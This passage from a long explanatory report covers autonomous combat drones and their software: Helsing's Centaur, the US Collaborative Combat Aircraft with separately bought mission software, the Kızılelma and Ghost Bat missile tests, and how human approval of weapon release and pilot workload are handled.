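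The third flight, on 3 June, was the most demanding. Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D and tracked it with sensor data. According to the aircraft's maker, Saab (2025), the test team varied the starting distances and speeds and switched off data from the command system to test the software's response. Cutting off the command data was a useful check, but much milder than enemy interference with the fighter's own sensors.

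Like Have Heat, the test produced no public success rate. Helsing says Centaur already has "human-level" ability in complex missions, but the published accounts include no comparison with human pilots.

Centaur learned by fighting copies of itself in simulation, and a Helsing executive estimated that it gained the equivalent of 50 pilot-years of experience in a few hours. This speed is an advantage for learning tactics, but if the simulator uses the wrong range for a missile, all that experience will contain the same error, and only flight tests or better data can correct it.

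The Gripen E had a practical advantage over the X-62A because it was a standard fighter whose flight controls are separate from the software that Saab updates. Saab could therefore fly Centaur in civil airspace without a special test aircraft.

### Jamming, deception and crowded skies

An enemy would try to corrupt the information these programs rely on. Search notes that when an aircraft loses GPS, the position it calculates from its own motion can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At 0.8 nautical miles an hour, it could be about 740 metres off after half an hour. Infrared sensors can lose a target that stands out poorly against the sky, and warning receivers can report radars that are not there.

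Training with bad data may help. Pope and colleagues' simulator had no sensor errors, and they listed random variations and incomplete information as future work. Search built a small, free simulator for this kind of research, in which a program flies an F-16 down a tunnel four wingspans wide. Researchers can change its sensors in days instead of months. Better training still would not guarantee that a program could handle a trick nobody had thought to simulate.

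Adding aircraft also makes the problem harder, because a four-against-four fight has 28 pairs of aircraft to consider, compared with one in a fight between two. The software has to decide which aircraft attacks which target, which one covers another, and what to do when a message does not arrive. Gorton and colleagues describe a common approach in which the training software can use information from every aircraft, but each aircraft later acts only on what it can observe itself. They call for more research on teams and on fights beyond visual range. In July 2026, DARPA still described live tests with several aircraft as a next step.

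These tests hardly involved telling friend from foe. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, the only other simulated aircraft was the enemy, so the program was never penalized for attacking a friendly aircraft or an airliner and could not learn to avoid doing so.

The programs in the tournament did not decide when to shoot either. Damage began automatically whenever the opponent was in the gun cone, and no ammunition was wasted. Centaur did recommend when to shoot, but it left the firing to the pilot.

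Kendall argued in 2023 that people could supervise the software but that "if a human being is in the loop, you will lose". His argument is strongest in a dogfight, where two aircraft approaching nose to nose at 2,000 feet have about a second before they pass. At 40 km, with a closing speed of 600 metres per second, the aircraft get 3 km closer if a pilot takes five seconds to approve a shot. That delay could still matter if the enemy fires first, but the pilot has time to make a decision, which may not be true in a close-range gunfight.

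## The US Collaborative Combat Aircraft: FQ-42A and FQ-44A

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), which the US Air Force ordered into production in June 2026, are small jet drones that will carry missiles and sensors alongside crewed fighters and take orders from a pilot in one of them. They have no cockpit, unlike the X-62A, in which safety pilots can take over from the software. The two types are the FQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44A Fury from Anduril, a much younger defence company. Prototypes have a Y in front of the name, as in YFQ-42A.

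### From prototypes to a production order

The Air Force chose the two companies in April 2024 from a field of five. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October, according to DefenseScoop. Janes reports that an operator started the YFQ-44A's first flight by pressing a button, and the drone then followed its planned path and landed by itself. Anduril uses the phrase "on the loop" to describe the operator's role in flying the aircraft, not in firing weapons.

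In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert, and the type did not fly again for a month. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) does not give the cause. The cause matters because a fault in the basic flight software would be more worrying than a broken part.

Despite the crash, the Air Force awarded both companies production contracts in June, four months ahead of schedule, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

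The planned number of aircraft has grown quickly. In 2024 the Air Force spoke of about 100 within five years. By June 2026 it planned to have more than 150 by the end of the decade and aimed for about 1,000 in the long term. In September it planned for at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

The Air Force has not disclosed the price. Kendall originally wanted each drone to cost between a quarter and a third as much as an F-35 fighter. In June 2026 Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said both types had met a goal of costing one third as much as an F-35. An F-35A now costs about $83 million, so a third is about $28 million.

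At a quarter to a third of an F-35's price, 500 drones would cost $10 billion to $14 billion, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion a year if spread evenly over the six budgets from 2027 to 2032. The 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million to buy aircraft and $150 million for advance procurement, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Annual spending on purchases would therefore have to rise to between one and a half and two times that combined amount. The request separately includes about $1.4 billion for development.

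### What the low price costs in endurance and stealth

| | FQ-42A Vengeance | FQ-44A Fury |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the design | General Atomics' Gambit family of drones | a drone that would play the enemy in pilot training |
| Combat radius | over 1,300 km | over 1,300 km |
| Where it carries missiles | in an internal bay or outside | under the wings |
| First missile shot | November 2026 | July 2026 |

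Combat radius is how far an aircraft can fly to carry out a mission and still return to base. The figures come from a chart that General David Allvin, then the Air Force chief of staff, published in May 2025. Early company figures for the Fury give a length of 6.1 metres, a wingspan of 5.2 metres and a maximum weight of about 2,270 kg, less than half that of a Reaper. General Atomics has published less about the size of the Vengeance.

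At 850 km/h, flying 1,300 km out and back takes about three hours. A drone that patrolled 650 km from base would have about an hour and a half on station. The jet endurance formula used for the Global Hawk shows why a small fighter cannot stay airborne much longer. With an assumed lift-to-drag ratio of 10 and a specific fuel consumption of 0.8 per hour, a three-hour flight uses fuel equal to 21% of take-off weight. A 24-hour flight would need 85%, leaving only 15% for the airframe, engine and payload.

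Short wings and a small fuel tank suit a CCA because it has to keep up with fighters but does not have to circle over one place all day. They also keep the aircraft small and therefore cheaper.

The two companies made different choices about stealth. The Fury has no weapons bay, and *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) describes one attachment point under each wing. The Vengeance can carry missiles inside. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, thinks this could determine survival near strong air defences.

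The bay helps more if the rest of the aircraft is stealthy, but neither company has published a radar cross-section. The radar in the earlier example detects an ordinary aircraft at 300 km. If two missiles and their mountings added, say, 0.2 m² to a drone's radar cross-section, that radar would detect a 0.1 m² drone at 95 km with its missiles inside and at 125 km with them outside. For a 0.01 m² drone, the distances would be 53 km and 114 km.

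The bay therefore benefits a very stealthy aircraft more than a moderately stealthy one, though both lose the same fuel space. Anduril's choice is reasonable if the Fury is meant to be cheap and numerous, but it would be hard to reverse later if the Air Force wanted a stealthier aircraft.

Carrying weapons externally makes it easier to try new ones. Newdick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury Has Been Fit Checked With Air-To-Ground Munitions*, reports that engineers have already checked how air-to-ground weapons fit on the Fury, although air combat is the Air Force's first planned role for both drones.

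### Mission software sold separately

The Air Force buys the CCA's mission software separately from the aircraft. Normally the company that sells a military aircraft also controls its software, so a customer that wants to change how the aircraft behaves has to go back to that company and often wait years.

The aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy, and another company can supply the mission autonomy. The two kinds of autonomy connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned interface standard. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) sets out this division of work.

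A-GRA specifies how the two programs exchange information but leaves each supplier free to decide how its own program works. A consortium that includes the Air Force developed the standard and a kit of programming tools for suppliers, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The Air Force published the standard for industry to use in July 2026.

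In simplified form, these are the messages that have to pass between the pilot and the two programs:

| From | To | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| pilot in the crewed fighter | mission software | a task, a target, an area to avoid |
| mission software | flight software | a route, height, speed or turn |
| flight software | mission software | position, fuel, faults |
| mission software | pilot | what the sensors have found, progress, a request for a decision |

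Suppose an F-22 pilot gives a drone a single order, to scout 60 km ahead, and leaves the steering to its software. The mission software plans a route around a known enemy radar and sends the flight software a heading, height and speed. The flight software moves the control surfaces and the throttle, and it limits any turn that would stall the drone or overload the wing. When the drone's sensors detect another aircraft, the mission software sends that aircraft's position to the F-22.

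The main advantage is speed, because engineers can change the drone's tactics without recertifying it, as on the X-62A. Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, reports that the split should also avoid redesigns that take several years.

Like the X-62A's limits, the flight software blocks only commands that are unsafe to fly, so it will still carry out a gentle turn towards an enemy missile battery.

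### Six suppliers and three funded competitors

In June 2026 the Air Force gave six companies contracts that let it license their mission software at any time over six years. The companies are Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, which bought the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials. The Air Force is paying Anduril, Collins and Shield AI to compete in two six-month rounds, and it plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. A supplier receives its full licence fee only if its software gives pilots a combat capability that meets their needs.

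*The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists buying the aircraft and software separately among the programme's strengths, because the government does not have to accept weak software to get a good aircraft.

The arrangement has kept the competition open so far. In February 2026 the Air Force was not considering Anduril's program, Lattice, for these aircraft, but four months later Lattice was one of the three funded competitors.

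Anduril's success also puts it in an awkward position. Aircraft manufacturers must fit other companies' mission software to their drones, so Anduril has to help Shield AI's software work well on the Fury while trying to sell the Air Force its own. An open standard makes it harder for Anduril to favour its own software, but the Air Force will still need to check that each company's software gets the same access to the aircraft.

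### Programs that changed places in flight

Three test flights or series of flights show how far the idea has come.

In February 2026, Collins' Sidekick software flew the YFQ-42A. For more than four hours, it carried out commands from a person on the ground, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a government web page about the standard.

On 24 February the YFQ-44A took off and flew to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over for a series of tests. Lattice then replaced Hivemind and repeated the tests before the aircraft landed. Helfrich revealed the swap at a conference, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports.

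Northrop Grumman did something similar with its Talon IQ test aircraft. Hivemind flew a combat patrol and manoeuvres for engaging a target, then handed control to Northrop's own software, Prism.

In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, Helfrich said the February tests proved that the Air Force was not "locked into a single solution or a single vendor". The swap on the YFQ-44A shows that one aircraft can accept two companies' programs, but not that one program can fly both aircraft well, because the Air Force paired Collins with General Atomics and Shield AI with Anduril.

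In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Ben Bradley of Shield AI said that the company's Hivemind software flies the General Atomics YFQ-42A only in simulation. Hivemind has flown the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone. This is encouraging, but a flight on the YFQ-42A would be better evidence that Hivemind can fly it.

Estimates of how long a swap takes also vary. According to the government page, a swap will take "hours rather than months", while Bradley said that fitting Hivemind to a new aircraft takes weeks. Both may be right if the first installation takes weeks and later updates take hours.

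None of these tests required much judgement from the software. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how pilots should use the drones. He compared the software to a student pilot who must first show that he can stay in his airspace and avoid other aircraft.

### A missile shot, step by step

The Air Force first had the YFQ-44A carry an inert missile to check how the aircraft handled. Engineers then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon and confirmed, in a simulated setting, that the drone followed its operator's commands exactly. In July 2026 the Air Force announced that the drone had fired its first real missile, an AIM-120 AMRAAM, over the Mojave Desert.

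Anduril has outlined the main steps of the July test. Combined with the way an AMRAAM normally works, they give this sequence for a shot in combat:

1. A sensor on the drone, a fighter or another aircraft detects a target. Software turns the readings into a track, a running estimate of the target's position, speed and direction.
2. The drone's mission software receives the track. In July this was Lattice.
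3. A person decides that the target is hostile and that the rules allow an attack, then orders the drone to engage it.
4. The mission software flies the drone to a position from which the missile can reach the target.
5. The drone passes the target's position to the missile and releases it. A Vengeance must first open its bay doors and push the missile clear of the aircraft.
6. The missile flies towards the place where it expects to meet the target, and can receive corrections on the way. Near the end it switches on its own radar.
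7. Sensors check whether the missile hit.

The corrections in step 6 are important at long range because the target can turn while the missile is in flight. If the target is 50 km away and approaching at 250 metres per second, a missile that averages 900 metres per second takes about 43 seconds to reach it, and the target moves almost 11 km in that time.

The target in the July test was "digital", meaning that it existed only as data. General Wilsbach told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target", but its radar had no real aircraft to find, so the test could not show whether the missile would have hit one. Turkish and Australian drones had already shot down real target aircraft in December 2025.

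The YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November, also at a digital target, becoming the first drone of its kind to fire an air-to-air missile from an internal bay. Launching from a bay is harder than launching from under a wing because the open doors disturb the air and the missile has to leave a confined space without touching the aircraft. General Atomics and the Air Force announced the result on 30 November.

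### What a person has to approve

A decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", according to the U.S. Air Force's announcement *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who is responsible for the Air Force's largest weapons programmes, said the test showed that the drone could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

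The two statements are consistent if the person picks one target and the software handles steps 4 and 5. That appears to be what happened in July, when an operator ordered the YFQ-44A to attack a particular track. The drone then did roughly what an AMRAAM already does after launch, but one step earlier in the sequence.

"Parameters" could cover much more than that. A pilot might order a drone to attack a single aircraft within the next 30 seconds, or any aircraft that enters a box 100 km wide in the next half hour. In the second case the software would select the target, so the drone would be an autonomous weapon system by the usual definition, even though a pilot had set the limits. The Air Force's promise that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" seems to rule this out, but the Air Force could make it clearer by saying how specific an order must be.

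If the enemy jams the drone's link to the pilot after the pilot has approved a shot, the drone could fire on an order that the pilot can no longer withdraw. A short time limit on each approval would reduce this danger, but some approvals would expire before the drone could fire. There is no mention of such a limit in the public announcements.

### How many drones one pilot can supervise

Kendall's early plan for 1,000 drones assumed two for each of 500 crewed fighters. There is little public evidence on whether a pilot can handle two drones, or many more, although this is one of the most important questions about the programme.

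*F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the first pilots to direct the drones, whom the Air Force calls "quarterbacks", will fly F-22s. The Air Force planned to equip 142 F-22s with tablets and other control equipment for about $86,000 per aircraft, according to NextGenDefense. The F-22's existing data link, which is hard to jam, is supposed to carry the pilots' orders to the drones.

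In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 over Nevada in a company-funded test. A year later an F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot's orders as high-level directives. Each test involved only one drone, so neither shows how well a pilot can divide attention between several.

A simple estimate, which robotics researchers call fan-out, helps to show what the answer depends on. If a drone can work alone for a while between orders, the number one person can handle is:

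number of drones = 1 + time each works alone ÷ time each order takes

If each order takes ten seconds and a drone then works alone for 60 seconds, the formula gives seven drones for a person with nothing else to do, since each drone takes up a seventh of that person's time. A pilot who needs half their time to fly a fighter and watch for threats could manage three.

In a fight the drones would need attention more often. If each could work alone for only 20 seconds, each would take up a third of the pilot's time, and the same pilot could manage only one. These figures are invented, but they show why a maximum number of drones per pilot means little unless the task is specified. Better mission software raises the limit by letting each drone work alone for longer.

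The rule on weapons sets a separate limit. In the earlier long-range example, the target came 3 km closer during the five seconds the pilot took to approve a shot. If four drones request approval at once, the fourth waits 20 seconds, and its target comes 12 km closer. A pilot may therefore be able to supervise many drones on patrol but only a few that are ready to shoot. Automation bias also becomes a greater danger when several requests are waiting.

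People inside and outside the Air Force already worry about pilots' workload. TWZ reports doubts about whether a tablet is a good way to control drones, especially in single-seat fighters such as the F-22 and F-35. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) cites an Air Force general's warning that pilots could be overwhelmed by data.

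A second crew member would help by managing the drones while the pilot flies. The F-15EX has two seats, which would allow this. One flew with an Australian-developed MQ-28 as part of the Experimental Operations Unit's activities during the 2026 Valiant Shield exercise, according to *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together* (D'Urso, 2026). But the Air Force's plan depends mostly on single-seat fighters, and a second crew member would reduce the savings from having no one in the drone.

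Trust also affects workload, because a pilot who does not trust a drone will keep checking it. Jensen wants pilots to question the software after each flight, as they question each other, and to have a large language model explain the drone's actions. This could save time, but a language model can produce a convincing explanation that does not match what the mission software computed. Pilots would need a way to check its answer against the recorded data.

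A speaker at the Mitchell Institute's panel *ASC22 Manned Unmanned Teaming Myth vs Reality* (2022) said that a CCA's effectiveness would depend mainly on how well it teamed with people, rather than on its weapons and sensors alone. If so, measuring pilots' workload with two, four and six drones would be as useful as another missile test.

### Range and bases

In May 2026 the House Armed Services Committee adopted language warning that future CCAs may need enough range to fly themselves from the continental United States to a distant war. The committee was especially concerned about China, whose long-range weapons threaten American bases on the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines.

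Distances in the Pacific support the committee's concern. Guam, the main American base farther from China, is about 2,750 km from Taiwan, more than twice the published combat radius. A drone that had to return to base would need to fly from somewhere closer, such as Okinawa or the northern Philippines, which are well within range of Chinese missiles.

Wilsbach replied that the drones had enough range to "hop" from base to base to reach a war. Hawaii is hard to reach because it lies about 3,800 km from California with no base in between. The longest leg of the northern route, through Alaska and the Aleutian Islands, is shorter, at about 2,800 km.

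A recent flight suggests such a leg may be possible. In early December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to Tyndall in Florida, about 2,900 km away. The Air Force withheld the details, so the drones may have stopped on the way. If they flew nonstop, Wilsbach's answer looks sound for getting the drones to the Pacific.

His answer does less to settle where the drones would fight from once they arrived. The Air Force hopes to spread aircraft over many small airfields so that an enemy cannot destroy them all at once. At Valiant Shield, the unit also tried a forward arming and refuelling point, a temporary site where crews quickly prepare an aircraft for its next flight. Small drones suit this better than large fighters, but each site still needs fuel, missiles, people and some protection.

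### Price and untried tactics

At about $28 million, a CCA would cost nearly as much as the Reapers that the Defense Innovation Unit considers too expensive to keep losing. The Air Force can argue that a CCA should be compared with an $83 million fighter and its pilot. That comparison is fair for jobs a fighter would otherwise do, such as carrying missiles to the front, but less convincing if commanders use the drones mainly to make the enemy use up missiles, which a much cheaper decoy could do. Nine companies have early contracts for the next group of CCAs, which Rogoway says could differ greatly from the first two in design and cost.

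The Air Force also ordered the drones before it had tried them in a large exercise. The first such exercise will be Emerald Flag in Florida this month, six months after the production contracts, and the Air Force will choose its main software supplier even later. Helfrich responds to this kind of concern by saying that the first version is only a start. "You're going to keep getting better and better," he said, because developers can respond to pilots' requests every day.

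That is a good answer for the software, but it works less well for the aircraft, because an update cannot add a weapons bay to a Fury or a larger fuel tank to either drone. If Emerald Flag shows that pilots need drones with more range or stealth, the Air Force will have to change the design during production or wait for the next group of aircraft. The Air Force says it will release only limited details after the exercise.

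## Turkey's Kızılelma and Australia's Ghost Bat

In late 2025, uncrewed jets from Turkey and Australia shot down real target aircraft with radar-guided missiles. More than half a year later, the first American CCA fired at a digital target. The Turkish company Baykar started with cheap propeller drones and later developed the Kızılelma ("red apple") jet. Boeing's Australian branch designed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat from the start to accompany crewed aircraft.

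### The TB2 and the spread of armed drones

Baykar became known for the Bayraktar TB2, a MALE drone that weighs about 700 kg at take-off, a seventh as much as a Reaper. It can fly for up to 27 hours at around 130 km/h and carries four small laser-guided bombs.

In the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan used TB2s in its 44-day war with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh. Much of the Armenian air defence consisted of old Soviet systems such as the Osa, whose missiles reach only about 5,000 metres, lower than a TB2 can fly. Azerbaijan also sent out old An-2 biplanes as bait. When Armenian crews revealed themselves by firing, drones could attack their launchers, and then the tanks and artillery the launchers had protected. The strike videos Azerbaijan published made the TB2 famous, but such videos leave out the misses. Israeli-made one-way attack drones, artillery and infantry also did much of the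 fighting.

Ukraine had similar success in the first weeks of the Russian invasion in 2022. Its TB2s hit vehicles in the columns advancing on Kyiv, including air-defence launchers. In May they attacked patrol boats near Snake Island in the Black Sea. The Russian army had advanced faster than it could organise its air defences. By summer it had overlapping radars, missiles and jammers in eastern Ukraine, and the Ukrainians mostly kept their TB2s further back and used them for reconnaissance.

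A slow drone has little chance against a working air defence. A TB2 flying straight over a missile battery with a range of 40 km is within reach for 37 minutes, compared with six for a jet at 800 km/h. The Reaper had the same weakness over Yemen and Iran.

The TB2 still sold very well. Anadolu Ajansı's *Türkiye’nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi* (2026), which relies on a company statement, reports export agreements with 37 countries for the TB2 and 16 for the larger Akıncı. The total is 40 countries, so at least 13 have agreements for both. Baykar's exports reached $2.2 billion in 2025, up from $1.8 billion in both 2023 and 2024.

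Export rules helped Turkey sell its drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement among 35 countries, discourages sales of drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. That covers the Reaper, and for years Washington sold armed Reapers to only a few allies. The TB2 carries 150 kg, well below the limit. The Akıncı is far above it but still has 16 buyers, so the limit evidently does not stop a government that wants to sell.

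Armed drones also let governments with few fighter jets bomb from the air, in civil wars as well as wars between states. In January 2022, a drone strike killed more than 50 people at a camp for displaced families in Dedebit, in northern Ethiopia. Bomb fragments found there matched a type that the TB2 carries.

### From propellers to a jet

The Akıncı, which first flew in 2019, has two turboprops, weighs about six tonnes and can carry roughly ten times the TB2's load. According to Janes, an Akıncı has intercepted an aerial target with the Eren, a small jet-powered munition meant for use against slow drones and light vehicles.

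The Kızılelma weighs up to 8.5 tonnes at take-off and carries 1.5 tonnes of equipment and weapons, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's Baykar signs deal to sell unmanned fighter jet to Indonesia* (2026). It is almost four times the weight given in early figures for Anduril's Fury. It can fly for a few hours, while the TB2 and Akıncı can stay up for about a day.

The Kızılelma has a single jet engine, two tail fins and canards, which are small wings in front of the main ones that help it turn. According to TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* (2025), the design favours performance over stealth.

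Turkey wanted an aircraft that other countries could not withhold. Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s unmanned Kizilelma fighter jet enters military service* (2026) links the project to Western export restrictions and to the 2020 US sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency. The Kızılelma's radar and missiles are Turkish, but the first prototypes flew with Ukrainian engines.

### The Turkish missile test

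The first Kızılelma flew in December 2022, but most of the weapons work took place in autumn 2025. Baykar began carrying weapons on the aircraft in September and dropped the first inert bombs in October. Daily Sabah (2025) reported that in a simulated attack in November, the drone's Murad radar detected a Turkish F-16 at 48 km and locked onto it.

The live shot followed on 29 November off Sinop, on the Black Sea coast, according to Baykar and Janes, though TWZ dates it a day earlier. Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) reports that a jet-powered target drone took off, the Kızılelma's own radar detected and tracked it, and the Kızılelma hit it with a Gökdoğan missile fired from under its wing. The Gökdoğan has a range of more than 65 km and its own radar, and it can receive updates from the launching aircraft, according to The Aviationist (2025).

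Five F-16s were also in the air, one of them as a safety aircraft. TWZ points out that they could have supplied the target's position for the launch or for mid-flight corrections. The drone probably found the target with its own radar, since Baykar's account of the radar is specific and Janes repeats it, but Baykar has not released data that would prove this.

Published accounts do not state who authorised the shot, or whether the drone's controllers were on the ground or in an F-16. A ground station is more likely, because control from a fighter would have been a considerable achievement that Baykar had good reason to advertise.

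### Seeing without being seen

Baykar claims that the Kızılelma can detect enemy aircraft before they detect it. Suppose an enemy fighter's radar can detect an F-16 at 150 km. By the fourth-root rule, the Kızılelma's radar cross-section would have to be (150 ÷ 48)⁴ ≈ 95 times smaller than the F-16's for it to get within 48 km undetected. The 48 km figure comes from one test and may not be the Murad radar's limit. If the Murad could detect an F-16 at 80 km, a cross-section about 12 times smaller would be enough.

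A twelvefold reduction is plausible for a small jet with a clean surface, but much harder to achieve with two missiles under the wings, as in the November test. The Murad radar's signal could also reveal the drone, though the Kızılelma could use its Toygun infrared sensor instead.

In July 2026 the Kızılelma dropped bombs from an internal bay for the first time. Carrying weapons internally should make it harder to detect on radar. Baykar has not announced an air-to-air missile launch from the bay, so the aircraft has not publicly demonstrated its fighter role in this stealthier configuration.

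### Three delivered, twelve ordered

On 19 November 2026, Baykar announced that it had handed over the first three Kızılelmas after 600 test and training flights. It called Turkey the first country with an uncrewed fighter in its inventory, but Al-Monitor notes that China put its GJ-11 into service in 2025. Baykar could argue that the GJ-11 doesn't count as a fighter because it is a strike aircraft and, as far as anyone outside China knows, has not shot anything down. Even so, three new aircraft are a very small force.

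Indonesia is the Kızılelma's first export customer. Under an agreement of May 2026, Baykar is to deliver 12 aircraft from 2028 and help set up local maintenance. Kadidal and Sharma (2026), in *SAHA 2026*, report a provision to increase the delivery to 48 aircraft, while Hürriyet Daily News' *Baykar signs first KIZILELMA export deal with Indonesia* (2026) describes an option for 48 more, which would make 60.

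According to Anadolu Ajansı, Baykar has also flown two Kızılelmas in close formation under software control, and one alongside Italian M-346 jets. Like the GJ-11's flight with a J-20, these flights do not show that a pilot can direct the drone.

### Ghost Bat: designed as a companion

The Ghost Bat first flew in 2021. It is 11.7 metres long, and Boeing lists its range as more than 3,700 km, about four and a half hours at 850 km/h. Crews can replace the whole nose to change sensors. Australia had made more than 100 test flights by about autumn 2025, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *CCA Moves Force Multiplication & Affordable Mass Closer to Reality*.

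Before the missile shot, Boeing and the Australian air force practised controlling the drones from an E-7A Wedgetail radar plane. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* quotes a Boeing executive saying that a Wedgetail had controlled two real Ghost Bats and a simulated third. A Wedgetail has operators at consoles in its cabin, so a fighter pilot doesn't have to direct the drones while flying.

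The shot took place on 8 December 2025 at the Woomera range in South Australia. Boeing (2025) describes the steps:

1. The Ghost Bat, the Wedgetail and an F/A-18F fighter took off from separate places.
2. An operator in the Wedgetail took charge of the Ghost Bat.
3. The F/A-18F joined the drone in formation, then identified and tracked the target.
4. The three aircraft shared the target data.
5. The Ghost Bat moved into position, and the Wedgetail authorised the attack.
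6. The Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 AMRAAM, which destroyed the target, a jet-powered Phoenix drone.

A missile can use another aircraft's data because it does not need the target's exact position. If the F/A-18F is 50 km from the target and its radar is wrong by half a degree, the estimated position is off by about 440 metres. A missile that switches on its own radar 15 km from the target and searches a cone 10 degrees wide covers an area about 2.6 km across, so the target would still be inside it.

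The arrangement is more likely to fail if the data stop. A target flying at 250 metres per second that starts a 5 g turn can be almost 1.8 km to one side ten seconds later, outside the cone. An enemy who cannot stop the missile may therefore defend itself nearly as well by jamming the missile's data links.

### An exercise in the Pacific and a first bomb

From 21 June to 1 July 2026, American airmen operated a Ghost Bat from Rota, a small island north of Guam, during the Valiant Shield exercise. According to *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026* (Tran, 2026), the operation required electricity for the control station, fuel for the generators, and communications for planning flights. The airmen also supplied guards.

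On one flight the drone joined an F-15EX fighter over the Philippine Sea. King reports in *F-15EX returns to Pacific* that the fighter had deployed to Kadena in Japan, about 2,300 km from Rota. The Air Force presented the flight as a milestone in teaming people with machines, but D'Urso found it unclear whether the F-15EX's crew ever controlled the drone or the two aircraft simply flew side by side.

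In December 2026, Boeing announced that the Ghost Bat had dropped its first bomb in a test off California. The drone flew itself to a release point along a route meant to limit its exposure to simulated threats, and an operator on the ground then authorised the attack. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon*, note that Boeing's video shows crews loading an inert bomb and that the company did not describe the target.

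### What Australia is paying for

Australia has contracted for 18 Ghost Bats: eight Block 1 test aircraft, nine improved Block 2s and the first Block 3. The Block 3 will have wings about 25% larger and internal bays for two AMRAAMs or four small bombs. Boeing, like General Atomics, has evidently concluded that it is better to carry missiles internally.

The day after the missile shot, the government announced about A$1.4 billion (US$929 million) for the programme (Australian Department of Defence, *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat*, 2025). The package includes six Block 2 aircraft and development of the Block 3. Divided among seven aircraft, counting one Block 3, the funding comes to about US$133 million each, far more than an F-35A. This isn't a fair unit price, because the money also pays for design and testing, but it shows how expensive a "cheap" drone is for a country that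 buys only a few. Export orders would spread the cost, and Boeing has mentioned Poland and the US Navy as possible customers.

### The two shots compared

| | Kızılelma | Ghost Bat |
|---|---|---|
| Target | jet-powered drone | jet-powered drone |
| Sensor that found it | the drone's own radar, according to Baykar | the F/A-18F's sensors |
| Missile | Gökdoğan, under the wing | AIM-120, under the fuselage |
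| Distance of the shot | unpublished | unpublished |
| Data from other aircraft | possible, unconfirmed | yes, shared among three aircraft |
| Human approval | no public account | from the Wedgetail |
| Maker's claim | first and only drone with air-to-air capability | "mature combat capable CCA" |
| What the test showed | one hit, probably with the drone's own radar | one hit with a crewed fighter's target data |

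Baykar and Boeing both claim too much. Baykar's release says no other uncrewed aircraft had managed an air-to-air shot, but TWZ notes that an American Predator fired a Stinger missile at an Iraqi fighter in 2002 and a Reaper shot down a target drone in 2017. The public record does support Baykar's narrower claim that the Kızılelma was the first uncrewed fighter to destroy a jet-powered target with a beyond-visual-range missile. Boeing can likewise claim the first such hit with an AIM-120. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) more cautiously called the Ghost Bat "one of the first" of its kind to hit an aerial target.

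Boeing also advertised "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities", although the crew of a fighter identified the target and the crew of a radar plane approved the attack. The drone's software handled the steps in between.

The missing distances also matter because "beyond visual range" describes what the missile is built for, and either drone could have fired from fairly close. Video of the Turkish shot shows the missile climbing after launch, which missiles do to fly further, so that shot was probably not very short.

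The Kızılelma had to do more in its test than the Ghost Bat, because it apparently used its own radar to target the other aircraft, while a crewed fighter supplied the Ghost Bat's targeting data. The Australian test was closer to how air forces expect to use these drones. A drone that fires on data from another aircraft can keep its own radar off, get nearer to the enemy and carry cheaper sensors. But it depends on data links that an enemy will try to jam, whereas a Kızılelma with a good radar could in principle finish the attack alone. It is unclear from the published accounts of the test whether Turkey would allow it to do so.

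### Europe after the joint fighter

France, Germany and Spain had planned to build a crewed fighter and drones to accompany it. The fighter project collapsed after long disputes between Dassault and Airbus over who would control the design. Work on the drones has continued because they can also fly with the Eurofighters and Rafales that European air forces already own.

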